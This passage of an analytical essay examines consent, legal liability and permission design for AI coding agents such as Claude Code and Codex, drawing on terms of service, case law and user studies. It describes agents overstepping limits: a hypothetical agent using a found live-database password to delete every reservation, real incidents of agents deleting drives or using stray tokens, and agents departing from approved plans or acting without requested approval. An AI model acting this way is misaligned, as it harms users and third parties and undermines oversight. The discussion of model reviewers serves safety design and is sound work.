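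The objection is that a user who continues past the notice has not authorized a reviewer, because a default is not a choice. Manual mode was also a default, but it prompted the user for permission one action at a time, whereas a session in auto mode may never do so.

Kiener's test allows a nudge if the company can justify it to the person it affects. Anthropic has a good reason to give someone who approves everything without reading it. Its case is weaker for someone who reads every command, since Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That person may never have set a starting mode, because Manual was already the default and suited them. Yet Claude Code showed such people only a notice, not the question it asked many people who had set another mode.

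Many people overestimate how carefully they read, so most of this group may be safer in auto mode. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, and that the mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. These motives don't make the safety argument wrong, but users could reasonably want to know about them. The default is easier to defend as a safety measure than as something users agreed to.

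### Is human participation indispensable?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that no model could replace people in decisions about an agent's security. They had surveyed 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons available by April, and gave five reasons:

- Users' requests are imprecise, so a model that checks actions against them works from a poor standard.
- Some requests lack information that no model could supply, however capable it is.
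- A model that guards another model may share its weaknesses.
- A rule that the user writes is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.
- None of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, which suggested that companies had learned not to rely on one.

The fifth reason no longer holds. Anthropic had already released auto mode as a preview in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April, but the survey's tables list neither as a model reviewer. By August, Anthropic had made its reviewer the default. The coding agent Qwen Code has another two-stage reviewer, described in its *Auto Mode* documentation, and Copilot's Assisted permissions also rely on a model.

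Wang and colleagues also wrote that "No deployed system trusts an LLM alone" to decide whether an action is safe. That is still true of Codex, where the sandbox limits what the reviewer has to judge. It is only narrowly true of Claude Code, where users can add their own rules and repeated blocks bring back the prompts. A user who has set up neither rules nor a sandbox depends on a model's decision for most risky commands.

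The evidence on shared weaknesses is mixed. The model reviewers caught most of the attacks in the companies' tests, so these weaknesses don't make model review useless, but neither company claims to have eliminated them. Model review should also be compared with how people actually review actions. Wang and colleagues themselves call current human participation "broken" and say that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". An imperfect model reviewer can still be safer than a person who has stopped reading the prompts.

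Their point about written rules is stronger, and both vendors make it too. Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule when they need a firm guarantee, and OpenAI advises them to configure the sandbox properly before relying on the reviewer. But when a built-in rule can't express the user's limit, a model may be the only way to apply it.

The first two reasons fit Anthropic's own results, since its reviewer most often failed by misjudging what a user had agreed to. Wang and colleagues expect better models to make fewer such errors but not to remove the ambiguity. When information is missing, a reviewer can sometimes handle the problem by blocking the action, even if it can't determine what the user wants. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each routine command, but their knowledge is still needed. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test data, and a folder called `test-2024`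 holds the only copy of a customer's records. If nothing in the conversation or the project mentions this, a good reviewer may detect that it can't determine whether the folder is safe to delete, but someone who knows what the folder contains still has to settle that question.

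## Does accepting a warning make the user responsible for the harm?

Claude Code's bypass dialog asks the user to accept responsibility for the agent's actions. Being responsible for a loss can mean at least three things: having authorized the act that caused it, being to blame for it, or having to pay for it.

Suppose a freelance developer maintains a small hotel company's booking system. The developer turns on bypass mode, accepts the warning dialog and asks the agent to remove some old test records. The agent finds the password for the company's live database in a settings file, uses it and deletes every reservation.

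The developer did not authorize the deletion, because bypass mode only let the agent act without asking first, and the task covered only test records. The developer also had no right to put the live data at risk, because it belonged to the hotel company.

Blame is a matter of degree. The developer was careless to leave the live password where an unsupervised agent could find it, and more so if they had made no backup. But if the hotel company had supplied the password and described it as harmless, much of the blame would shift to the company. The vendor would also deserve some blame if it knew, and had not told users, that its agent often used passwords it came across.

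Who pays depends largely on contracts. A developer who promised to keep the company's data safe might have to pay for the whole loss, even if they didn't authorize it and the vendor was partly at fault.

### What users accept in the terms

Users accept responsibility in the terms of service as well as in the dialog. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user "responsible for all Inputs you submit to our Services and all Actions", where "Actions" are things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. The clause does not distinguish between autonomy levels, so it covers a command that the user read and approved as well as one that ran overnight in bypass mode.

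OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, state in a section on "dots and related agentic features": "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. The section does not name Codex, and the separate Codex section covers only software licenses, so it is unclear whether Codex counts as a related feature.

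OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their liability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, exclude damages for lost data. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a separate liability limit for business customers' use of beta and preview features. That limit probably covered auto mode when Anthropic launched it as a research preview.

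| Terms | Most the provider would pay | Who covers the provider if someone else sues it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individual plans | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The user |
| Anthropic, preview features for businesses | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | These terms do not specify |
| OpenAI, individual services | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | The user, if a business or organization |

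Under these limits, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. If the hotel company sued Anthropic, the developer might have to reimburse Anthropic's legal costs. Anthropic's general commercial terms also exclude liability for lost data and cap total liability at 12 months' payments, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms.

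Both companies limit their liability only as far as the law allows, so these terms do not settle what a court would decide. Courts may also have few chances to rule on them, because OpenAI's individual users agree to settle most disputes by private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. For consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, a separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps the clause about "all Actions" but does not exclude liability where the law forbids it.

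The terms also fit poorly with how the companies present their products. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on any action without "independently confirming" its accuracy, yet it promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave a model running for hours. A user could check the result afterward, but by then a deletion may be permanent.

A provider could accept more of the risk. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' consumer terms, points out that a business building an agent on another company's model can promise its own customers more than the model's maker does.

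### Authority and assumed risk in American law

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which does not bind courts but often guides them. An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. The authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the task.

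A human contractor given the same instructions could not reasonably believe that the developer wanted to lose live bookings. The instruction "stop asking me about every step" would not change that, because it affects how the contractor works without adding to the task. Under this test, the deletion falls outside the agent's actual authority.

However, this finding does little to protect the developer. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so legally the developer is closer to someone whose script went wrong than to someone whose contractor disobeyed. Treating the AI model as an employee might not help either, because employers are generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even when the employee disobeyed an instruction.

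A user's permission may also not be enough when an agent acts on another company's system. Pattison and colleagues describe a preliminary injunction in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over an agent's access to Amazon's site. The court's reasoning points toward requiring authorization from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, choosing a permissive autonomy level would not make the agent's access lawful if the platform had forbidden it.

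The vendor could argue instead that the user assumed the risk. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person can do this expressly, by agreeing in advance not to hold someone liable, or by conduct. Courts generally enforce express agreements unless they conflict with public policy, though many refuse to excuse gross negligence. A person assumes a risk by conduct only if they know about it, understand how unreasonable it is and accept it voluntarily. Many states no longer treat assumption of risk by conduct as a complete defense and reduce the person's compensation by their share of the fault.

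The bypass dialog resembles an express agreement, but accepting "responsibility" is less precise than agreeing not to sue for lost data. If a court treated the keystroke only as evidence of conduct, it would have to ask what the user understood, a test close to informed consent. In either case, the developer accepted the risk only for themselves, not for the hotel company, which never saw the dialog.

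### A warning and a safer design

American product liability law also limits how far a warning protects a manufacturer from liability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. According to a comment on the rule, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out should normally do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

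For a coding agent, the alternative design might be a sandbox that is on by default, a check before mass deletions, or an automatic backup. A vendor could answer that it already offers safer levels and that the user rejected them. The claimant would then have to show that the permissive level itself could have been safer without losing its purpose. Claude Code prompts the user before deleting critical folders even in bypass mode, which suggests that some protection is possible at that level.

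The hotel company would face two further obstacles. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Product liability also generally covers injury to people and damage to property, not purely financial loss, so a court would have to decide whether deleted bookings count as damaged property.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Drivers have already tested some of these arguments in court. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

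Tesla had warned drivers, in the manual and on the car's screen, to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025, a Miami jury still assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and McGee 67%. It was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defense side. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

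Tesla's marketing may have weakened its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. A vendor could face a similar argument if it advertises an agent as able to work alone for hours while its terms require the user to check every action.

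Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber joined a brief arguing that the verdict would wrongly oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, particularly since the jury mainly blamed the driver. A court could accept the Foundation's argument and still hold Tesla liable for its share of the compensation.

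The verdict is useful here because the jury held both Tesla and the driver partly responsible, even though Tesla had warned the driver. But the people who sued had never agreed to Autopilot's risks, so the case is a better guide to the hotel company's position than to the position of a developer who loses their own files. A death also supports much stronger legal claims than a lost database does.

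### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than American law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

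A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Its labels and instructions, including clear warnings, affect that expectation. But the European Union states in the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, that a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by "a lack of concentration". That example concerns people operating machinery, but a court could apply the same reasoning to someone who approves the fortieth permission prompt without reading it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior also remains liable for harm that behavior causes.

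Article 15 prevents a company from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so a $100 limit in the terms of service has no effect on an injured person's claim if it falls within the directive. The user's choice of autonomy level can still matter, because Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. Vendors will probably argue that users were at fault if they turned on bypass mode when the agent had access to irreplaceable files. Users can reply that they only used a setting the vendor had built and offered.

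Article 13 has a different rule for mistakes by anyone other than the injured person. If a user's agent deletes a relative's family photographs because of a defect, the vendor cannot use the user's carelessness to reduce what it owes the relative. National law may let the vendor recover part of that money from the user afterward. Article 15 protects the injured person, so it might not invalidate a clause that makes the user reimburse the vendor.

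The directive's largest gap is data used for work. It covers the destruction of data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, and the recitals exclude even data used partly for those purposes. Only individuals can receive compensation, and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. The hotel company would therefore get nothing for its database, and neither would most programmers for their employers' code.

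If the photographer who lost a drive to Antigravity had the same thing happen with a defective agent that came onto the market after the start date, he could claim for family pictures. He could not claim for pictures taken for clients or pictures he used both personally and for work. He would usually have no financial loss from files he could restore from a backup at no cost.

Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard with an AI model. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A log of the agent's commands could be valuable evidence in such a case.

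### Does the AI Act require human oversight of these tools?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article generally doesn't cover coding agents, though these duties would suit them well. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products or systems intended for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent fits neither category, but one that a company set up to rank job applicants could count as high-risk.

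The Act originally set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On either timetable, Article 14 does not protect a programmer who chooses bypass mode for everyday work.

### Should professionals bear the loss?

There is a good case that professionals who choose a plainly labeled setting should bear the loss. They know what a deletion command does, and they benefit from the faster work. They can also prevent the loss more easily than the vendor, since a developer can make a backup or remove a live password in minutes, while the vendor does not know which files on the computer matter. If vendors had to pay for every deleted database, they would probably raise prices or withdraw the permissive settings, even from people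 who use them safely inside a container.

American courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company's employee sued the manufacturer of a school bus that had injured her while reversing. The manufacturer had offered a back-up alarm as an option, and the bus company had declined it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a seller is not liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if the buyer knows the product well and knows the equipment is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of its own use.

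An experienced programmer who turns off the sandbox inside a disposable container meets all three conditions, while a newcomer who follows an online guide to "Full access" may meet none. The freelance developer knew the product and could have weighed the risk, but it is hard to call bypass mode reasonably safe on a computer that holds a client's live password.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, gives a reason to be cautious about holding the user responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little real control, which protects the system's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.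 Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on their errors, although automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

Jenkins and colleagues argue that to have real rather than nominal control, an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` has the power to refuse it but may not know enough to see that they should. An employee whose company accepted the bypass warning on their behalf may lack the authority to choose a safer autonomy level.

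By this measure, Elish's objection is strongest at the cautious levels, where a person appears to control each action. A user in Manual mode who approves a misleading prompt leaves a record of agreeing to the command that did the damage, and a vendor or employer could easily use that record against them. That user may still have taken more care than someone who turned the prompts off.

The objection is weaker for the freelance developer. They chose to give up control over the deletion beforehand, when they still had time to move the password, rather than being given control in name only. They should therefore bear much of the hotel company's loss. The vendor should bear more when the user could not have foreseen or prevented the failure, for example if the product ran commands without asking at a level where the vendor had promised it would ask.

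### Proposals to make AI companies pay

Several American proposals would shift more of the cost to AI companies. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would void contracts between businesses that pass a frontier AI developer's liability to others. Under that law, developers, distributors and businesses that deploy a model could all be liable, each according to how much it contributed to the harm.

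The SAFE AI Act, proposed in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). As of December 4, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under such a rule, the hotel company might be able to claim damages from the model's developer even though the freelancer had accepted the bypass dialog. The freelancer, as the user rather than a third party, would still have to rely on other law to claim for any of their own files that the agent deleted.

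## Which designs leave users better informed?

Designers can act before an agent does harm by changing when it asks for permission, what the request shows and how long the user's answer applies. Researchers have tested several such designs with users, but most of the studies are small, and few measured what users understood.

### Rules that users write in advance

Someone who keeps getting the same permission prompt could instead set a rule that answers it every time. Coding tools already have allow rules, but these match the text of commands, which means little to most non-programmers. Yan tested rules about consequences instead. Users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. In principle, such rules both authorize the agent and help users understand what they are authorizing, since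 people know what deletion is even if they have never heard of `rm`.

Yan preregistered the study, filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and ran it in August 2026 with 113 Americans who had no professional software background. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by phoning the airport to confirm a flight, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

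One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first wrote one rule for each of four categories of action, then saw prompts only where their rule was "ask". Five actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules first |
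|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people helped by the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against chance findings. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small and uncertain to count as a benefit.

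Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten, so they put off most decisions until a prompt appeared. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

The 67% approval rate partly reflects who saw the prompts, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. This can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which covers every overreach action, whether or not it produced a prompt.

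Participants had some reason to choose "ask", partly because the categories were broad. Before the simulated day, Yan gave them two examples in each category, and in 66 of 140 cases they wanted the two handled differently. "Never delete anything" would also stop the assistant from removing a duplicate file, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. But broad categories don't fully explain the choice, since 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the study was overreach. They couldn't have known that "never" would block no necessary actions in that category.

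Approving overreach can be reasonable, since a user may be glad of help they didn't request. All 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt about phoning the airport approved it. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, which is harder to explain this way. Yan can't tell whether they had reconsidered or given in.

Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control. A vendor therefore can't conclude that its design protects customers just because they say they feel in control.

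Yan first assigned people at random but then recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group, which was short of participants, so the final groups were not fully random. Among the 94 usable participants from the first stage, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it. But only 16 of those 94 were rule-writers. The participants also had no money or data at stake, and the three designs differed in more than who wrote the rules.

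Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose that rule. After a user approves several messages to one person, the product could also offer a rule for that recipient alone. Either change might turn a vague preference into a decision, but the product would still have to recognize which tools delete data or spend money. In a separate test, Yan's classifier would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

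### Approving a plan

Approving a plan comes closer to specific consent than choosing an autonomy level does, because users agree to a particular piece of work before it begins. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so many evidently engage with them. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a tool that makes plans easier to question. The tool marks the agent's assumptions and decisions, lets the developer comment on each one, and lists criteria for judging the finished work.

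Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint they felt more in control (4.13 against 3.25 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said it helped them better understand what the agent would do. But they did not score significantly higher on a three-question quiz, which they answered from memory.

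The quiz had so few participants and questions that it could have missed a real improvement, and two of the questions were about the existing code instead of the plan. Even so, the results don't support the developers' belief that they understood more. Reviewing and revising a plan also took longer with Waypoint, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2 in the ordinary plan modes.

Developers used the extra time in more encouraging ways. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with six times without it, and they corrected or added to the software's required behavior 15 times, compared with seven. When agents carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 developer requests that Felder and colleagues could trace in the Waypoint condition, and 11 of the 18 they could trace in the ordinary plan modes. The requests differed between the two conditions, so the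 comparison is only suggestive.

An approved plan tells the agent what to do but doesn't prevent it from doing something else. One developer using an ordinary plan mode approved a plan to make a change through one shared piece of code, but the agent made most of the change separately across 34 files. Felder and colleagues argue that a product should record such departures and ask for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. Users could then withdraw consent before the agent continues.

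Developers may also accept a plan because they expect to check the result. Before designing the tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often for this reason or because they could reverse the work. Accepting a plan on those grounds is sensible for a change to version-controlled code, but it fails when the plan includes deleting live data.

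### Checkpoints during the work

At a checkpoint, the agent stops partway through a task so that the user can confirm the work so far. This makes consent easier to revoke, because a user who wants to change course has less to undo. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a way to decide where to put checkpoints.

Their model calculates which checkpoints minimize the expected total time, based on the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time a user needs to check the work, find a mistake and have the agent redo it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Frequent checkpoints take time, but they let the user catch mistakes before later steps build on them. In a five-step example where the first two steps are the least reliable, the best schedule has frequent checks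 at first and no check between the last two steps.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

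The study did not compare checkpoints with plan approval or with a prompt for every action, and it measured time and preference instead of understanding. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a failed step, so it could place a checkpoint just after the agent deletes a database. To protect consent, a product would need to stop before any irreversible step, even one the agent rarely gets wrong.

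Users' expectations may be a poor guide to where checkpoints belong. Many participants thought shopping was trivial and expected few interruptions, but the agent often made mistakes on shopping tasks.

### Prompts that show the effect

People may want to preview an agent's action before it happens. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, using a test account. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 objected to this, and 18 said they wanted a preview, though the average rating for the result was 3.70 out of 5.

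Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without further authorization. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Taken literally, that instruction was consent to send the email, but the student probably assumed there would be a chance to read it first, which the agent did not offer.

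Students felt far more strongly that the agent should ask before handling the email (4.65 out of 5) than before checking which version of an assignment to submit (2.40), although the researchers considered the assignment the higher-stakes task. This may be because an email reaches another person and can't be recalled, while a student can still check bad advice about an assignment before submitting it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

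Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews, and Salerno and colleagues also recommend making reversibility clearer to developers. A prompt might show "Delete 214 photographs in Family/2019. No backup found." instead of a raw `rm -rf` command. This would improve disclosure and understanding while the user can still refuse.

The evidence for fuller prompts is promising but mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information than a conventional prompt gives. But Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and participants who judged every action still approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

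A product must also be able to predict the effect accurately. For `python3 setup.py`, that means working out everything the script might do. A mistaken "you can undo this" could be more dangerous than no label, so when the product can't predict the effect, the prompt should state that the effect is unknown.

Prompts can also show how far an approval extends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. An ordinary prompt offers "Allow Once" or "Always Allow", and "Always Allow" covers every later email, regardless of attachment or recipient. The paper's system, ConLeash, offers permissions limited to particular files and recipients. It records the data's source, destination and sensitivity, along with what the action does, and prompts the user again when a later action goes beyond what they allowed.

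In a test on 984 recorded or constructed sequences of tool use, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions run and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the permission. On 50 real sessions, it caught 95.5%. Sixteen people tried it, and 15 preferred it to the ordinary prompts. They granted its limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones in the ordinary design. The benefit of granting more standing permissions depends on how narrow people make them. ConLeash's strength is that it limits what a permission covers without requiring the user to write rules in advance.

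### Predicting the user's answer

A product could also learn from a user's past answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a system for decisions about sharing personal data. Their 205 participants decided whether an imagined assistant could share items such as passport details with particular tools. The system combines a language model that is given the user's earlier answers with a method for finding people who answered similarly.

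The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that shared everything would have scored 69%, because Wu and colleagues tested only on answers of "always share" or "never share", and most of those were "always". The system scored 66.9% with no previous answers from a user, and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier requests.

The full system would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused, which is the more important number for consent. When the system answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

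Predicting users' choices could reduce the number of prompts, which might leave people with more attention for the ones that remain. But correctly guessing that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement, which is the usual objection to presumed consent. Past choices can also be mistaken. When study participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a system trained on those answers would repeat the error. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt, so a system trained on their choices would learn to do the same. It would be safer to use predictions to suggest narrow rules that the user can accept or reject.

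### Four designs to put to a trial

Indirect evidence supports several other designs. Serious losses are too rare to measure in a small trial, so a trial of any of these designs would have to test what users understand and how they respond to staged dangers.

**Permissions that expire.** An allow rule or autonomy level could lapse after a month, or when the task ends. This time limit would help bound the scope of the user's agreement, but having to renew it would probably irritate users. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes OpenClaw users who objected to being asked about steps they had already approved. One thought the repeated requests meant they had set up the agent incorrectly.

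A trial could randomly assign users permanent or expiring permissions. After a few months, researchers would ask both groups to list what their agent may do without approval and compare the answers with the settings. They could also add a permission the user never granted to the renewal list, to find out how many people renew everything without reading it. If expiry led users to switch to bypass mode, that would be a strong argument against expiry.

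**Warnings repeated when the risk changes.** A product could repeat its warning when the agent gains access to a new account or a live database, or when the vendor expands what a level permits. The warning would then describe a risk the user faces, and it might hold people's attention better than one shown at every start, particularly if its appearance also changed. A trial would measure whether users could name what the agent could now access, and whether they changed the level or removed the access before continuing. It should also count false alarms, where the risk had not really changed, because these would lead people to ignore other warnings. The design would still miss some dangers. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so no new connection would have triggered a warning.

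Before turning on bypass mode, the user would take a comprehension check of two or three questions, such as "Can the agent delete files outside this project?" and "If you type 'don't delete anything', will the product block a deletion?" The answers would give the vendor the kind of evidence of understanding that "demonstrably informed consent" requires. The Waypoint study is a good reason to test users' understanding instead of relying on their own belief that they understand.

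In a trial, one group would see the ordinary dialog and another would see the dialog plus the check. A month later, both groups would answer questions that weren't in the check. Researchers would also record how many people chose a safer level or made a backup, and how many avoided the check by copying the answers or putting the flag in a script. If the check proved too annoying to give to everyone, a vendor could give it to a sample of users to find out whether its warning worked.

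**Levels available only inside a sandbox.** A product could keep bypass mode locked until it detected a container or another working boundary, rather than leaving isolation to the user. This would support bounded scope and leave the user less to understand. It might also suit inexperienced users, since the students in the OpenClaw experiment agreed (4.00 out of 5) that they would be comfortable with OpenClaw only in a sandbox or other low-risk setting.

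People can defeat a sandbox by giving it access to everything they need, including their home folder and live passwords. A trial should place decoy files and credentials outside the project and measure how often the agent can reach them. It should also measure how many tasks fail, how many users give the sandbox more access to finish them, and whether those users can say what is still exposed. A sandbox that protects the laptop may not protect a remote database if the database's password is inside the sandbox.

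### What products and research each lack

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude's desktop agent Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. They examined the products in May and June 2026, so some details may have changed.

The products mostly offered no option between frequent prompts and decisions by a model that the user could barely influence. Sometimes even the choice between these two was unclear. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes acted without asking, so even a user who read the label carefully could be misinformed. In one test it created an email draft, and the browser console showed that Claude had marked the action as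 requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner found no way to prevent this except to revoke the tool's access.

Once a user had given a Cowork session access to a folder, the access returned whenever they reopened the session, and Michael and Roesner could find no way to withdraw it within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Codex was clearer. It had a visible switch for its automated reviewer, which was off by default, though users could not set it separately for each tool.

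The 21 research proposals aimed for little effort from the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgment, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the products allowed at least in part. Without that option, users cannot cancel a permission they gave by mistake, even if the rules are strictly enforced. Two proposals updated their rules from a user's choices without letting the user prevent or reverse the update.

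A product would leave users better informed if it adopted the narrow permissions that ConLeash offers, listed them in one place with a button to cancel each, and stated plainly when a model will decide instead of the user.

### One warning, before and after

OpenAI's settings table for Codex contains a very short warning about the `--yolo` flag, which gives the agent full access:

> No sandbox; no approvals

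The table adds that the flag is "not recommended", but does not name a single thing the user could lose. A version written to meet the five tests of consent could appear when someone first uses the flag:

> Codex will run commands without asking you, and nothing will confine it to this project.
>
> It could delete any file that you can delete, or send your passwords and private files to another computer. Some losses may be permanent.
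>
> Codex will usually follow an instruction such as "don't delete anything", but nothing will block the deletion if it doesn't.
>
> Don't continue if Codex can reach data that you have no right to put at risk.
>
> Auto-review also interrupts you rarely, and it keeps Codex inside its sandbox unless a second model approves an exception.
>
> Full access ends when you close Codex. You can stop it sooner, but that won't restore deleted files or recall data it has sent.
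>
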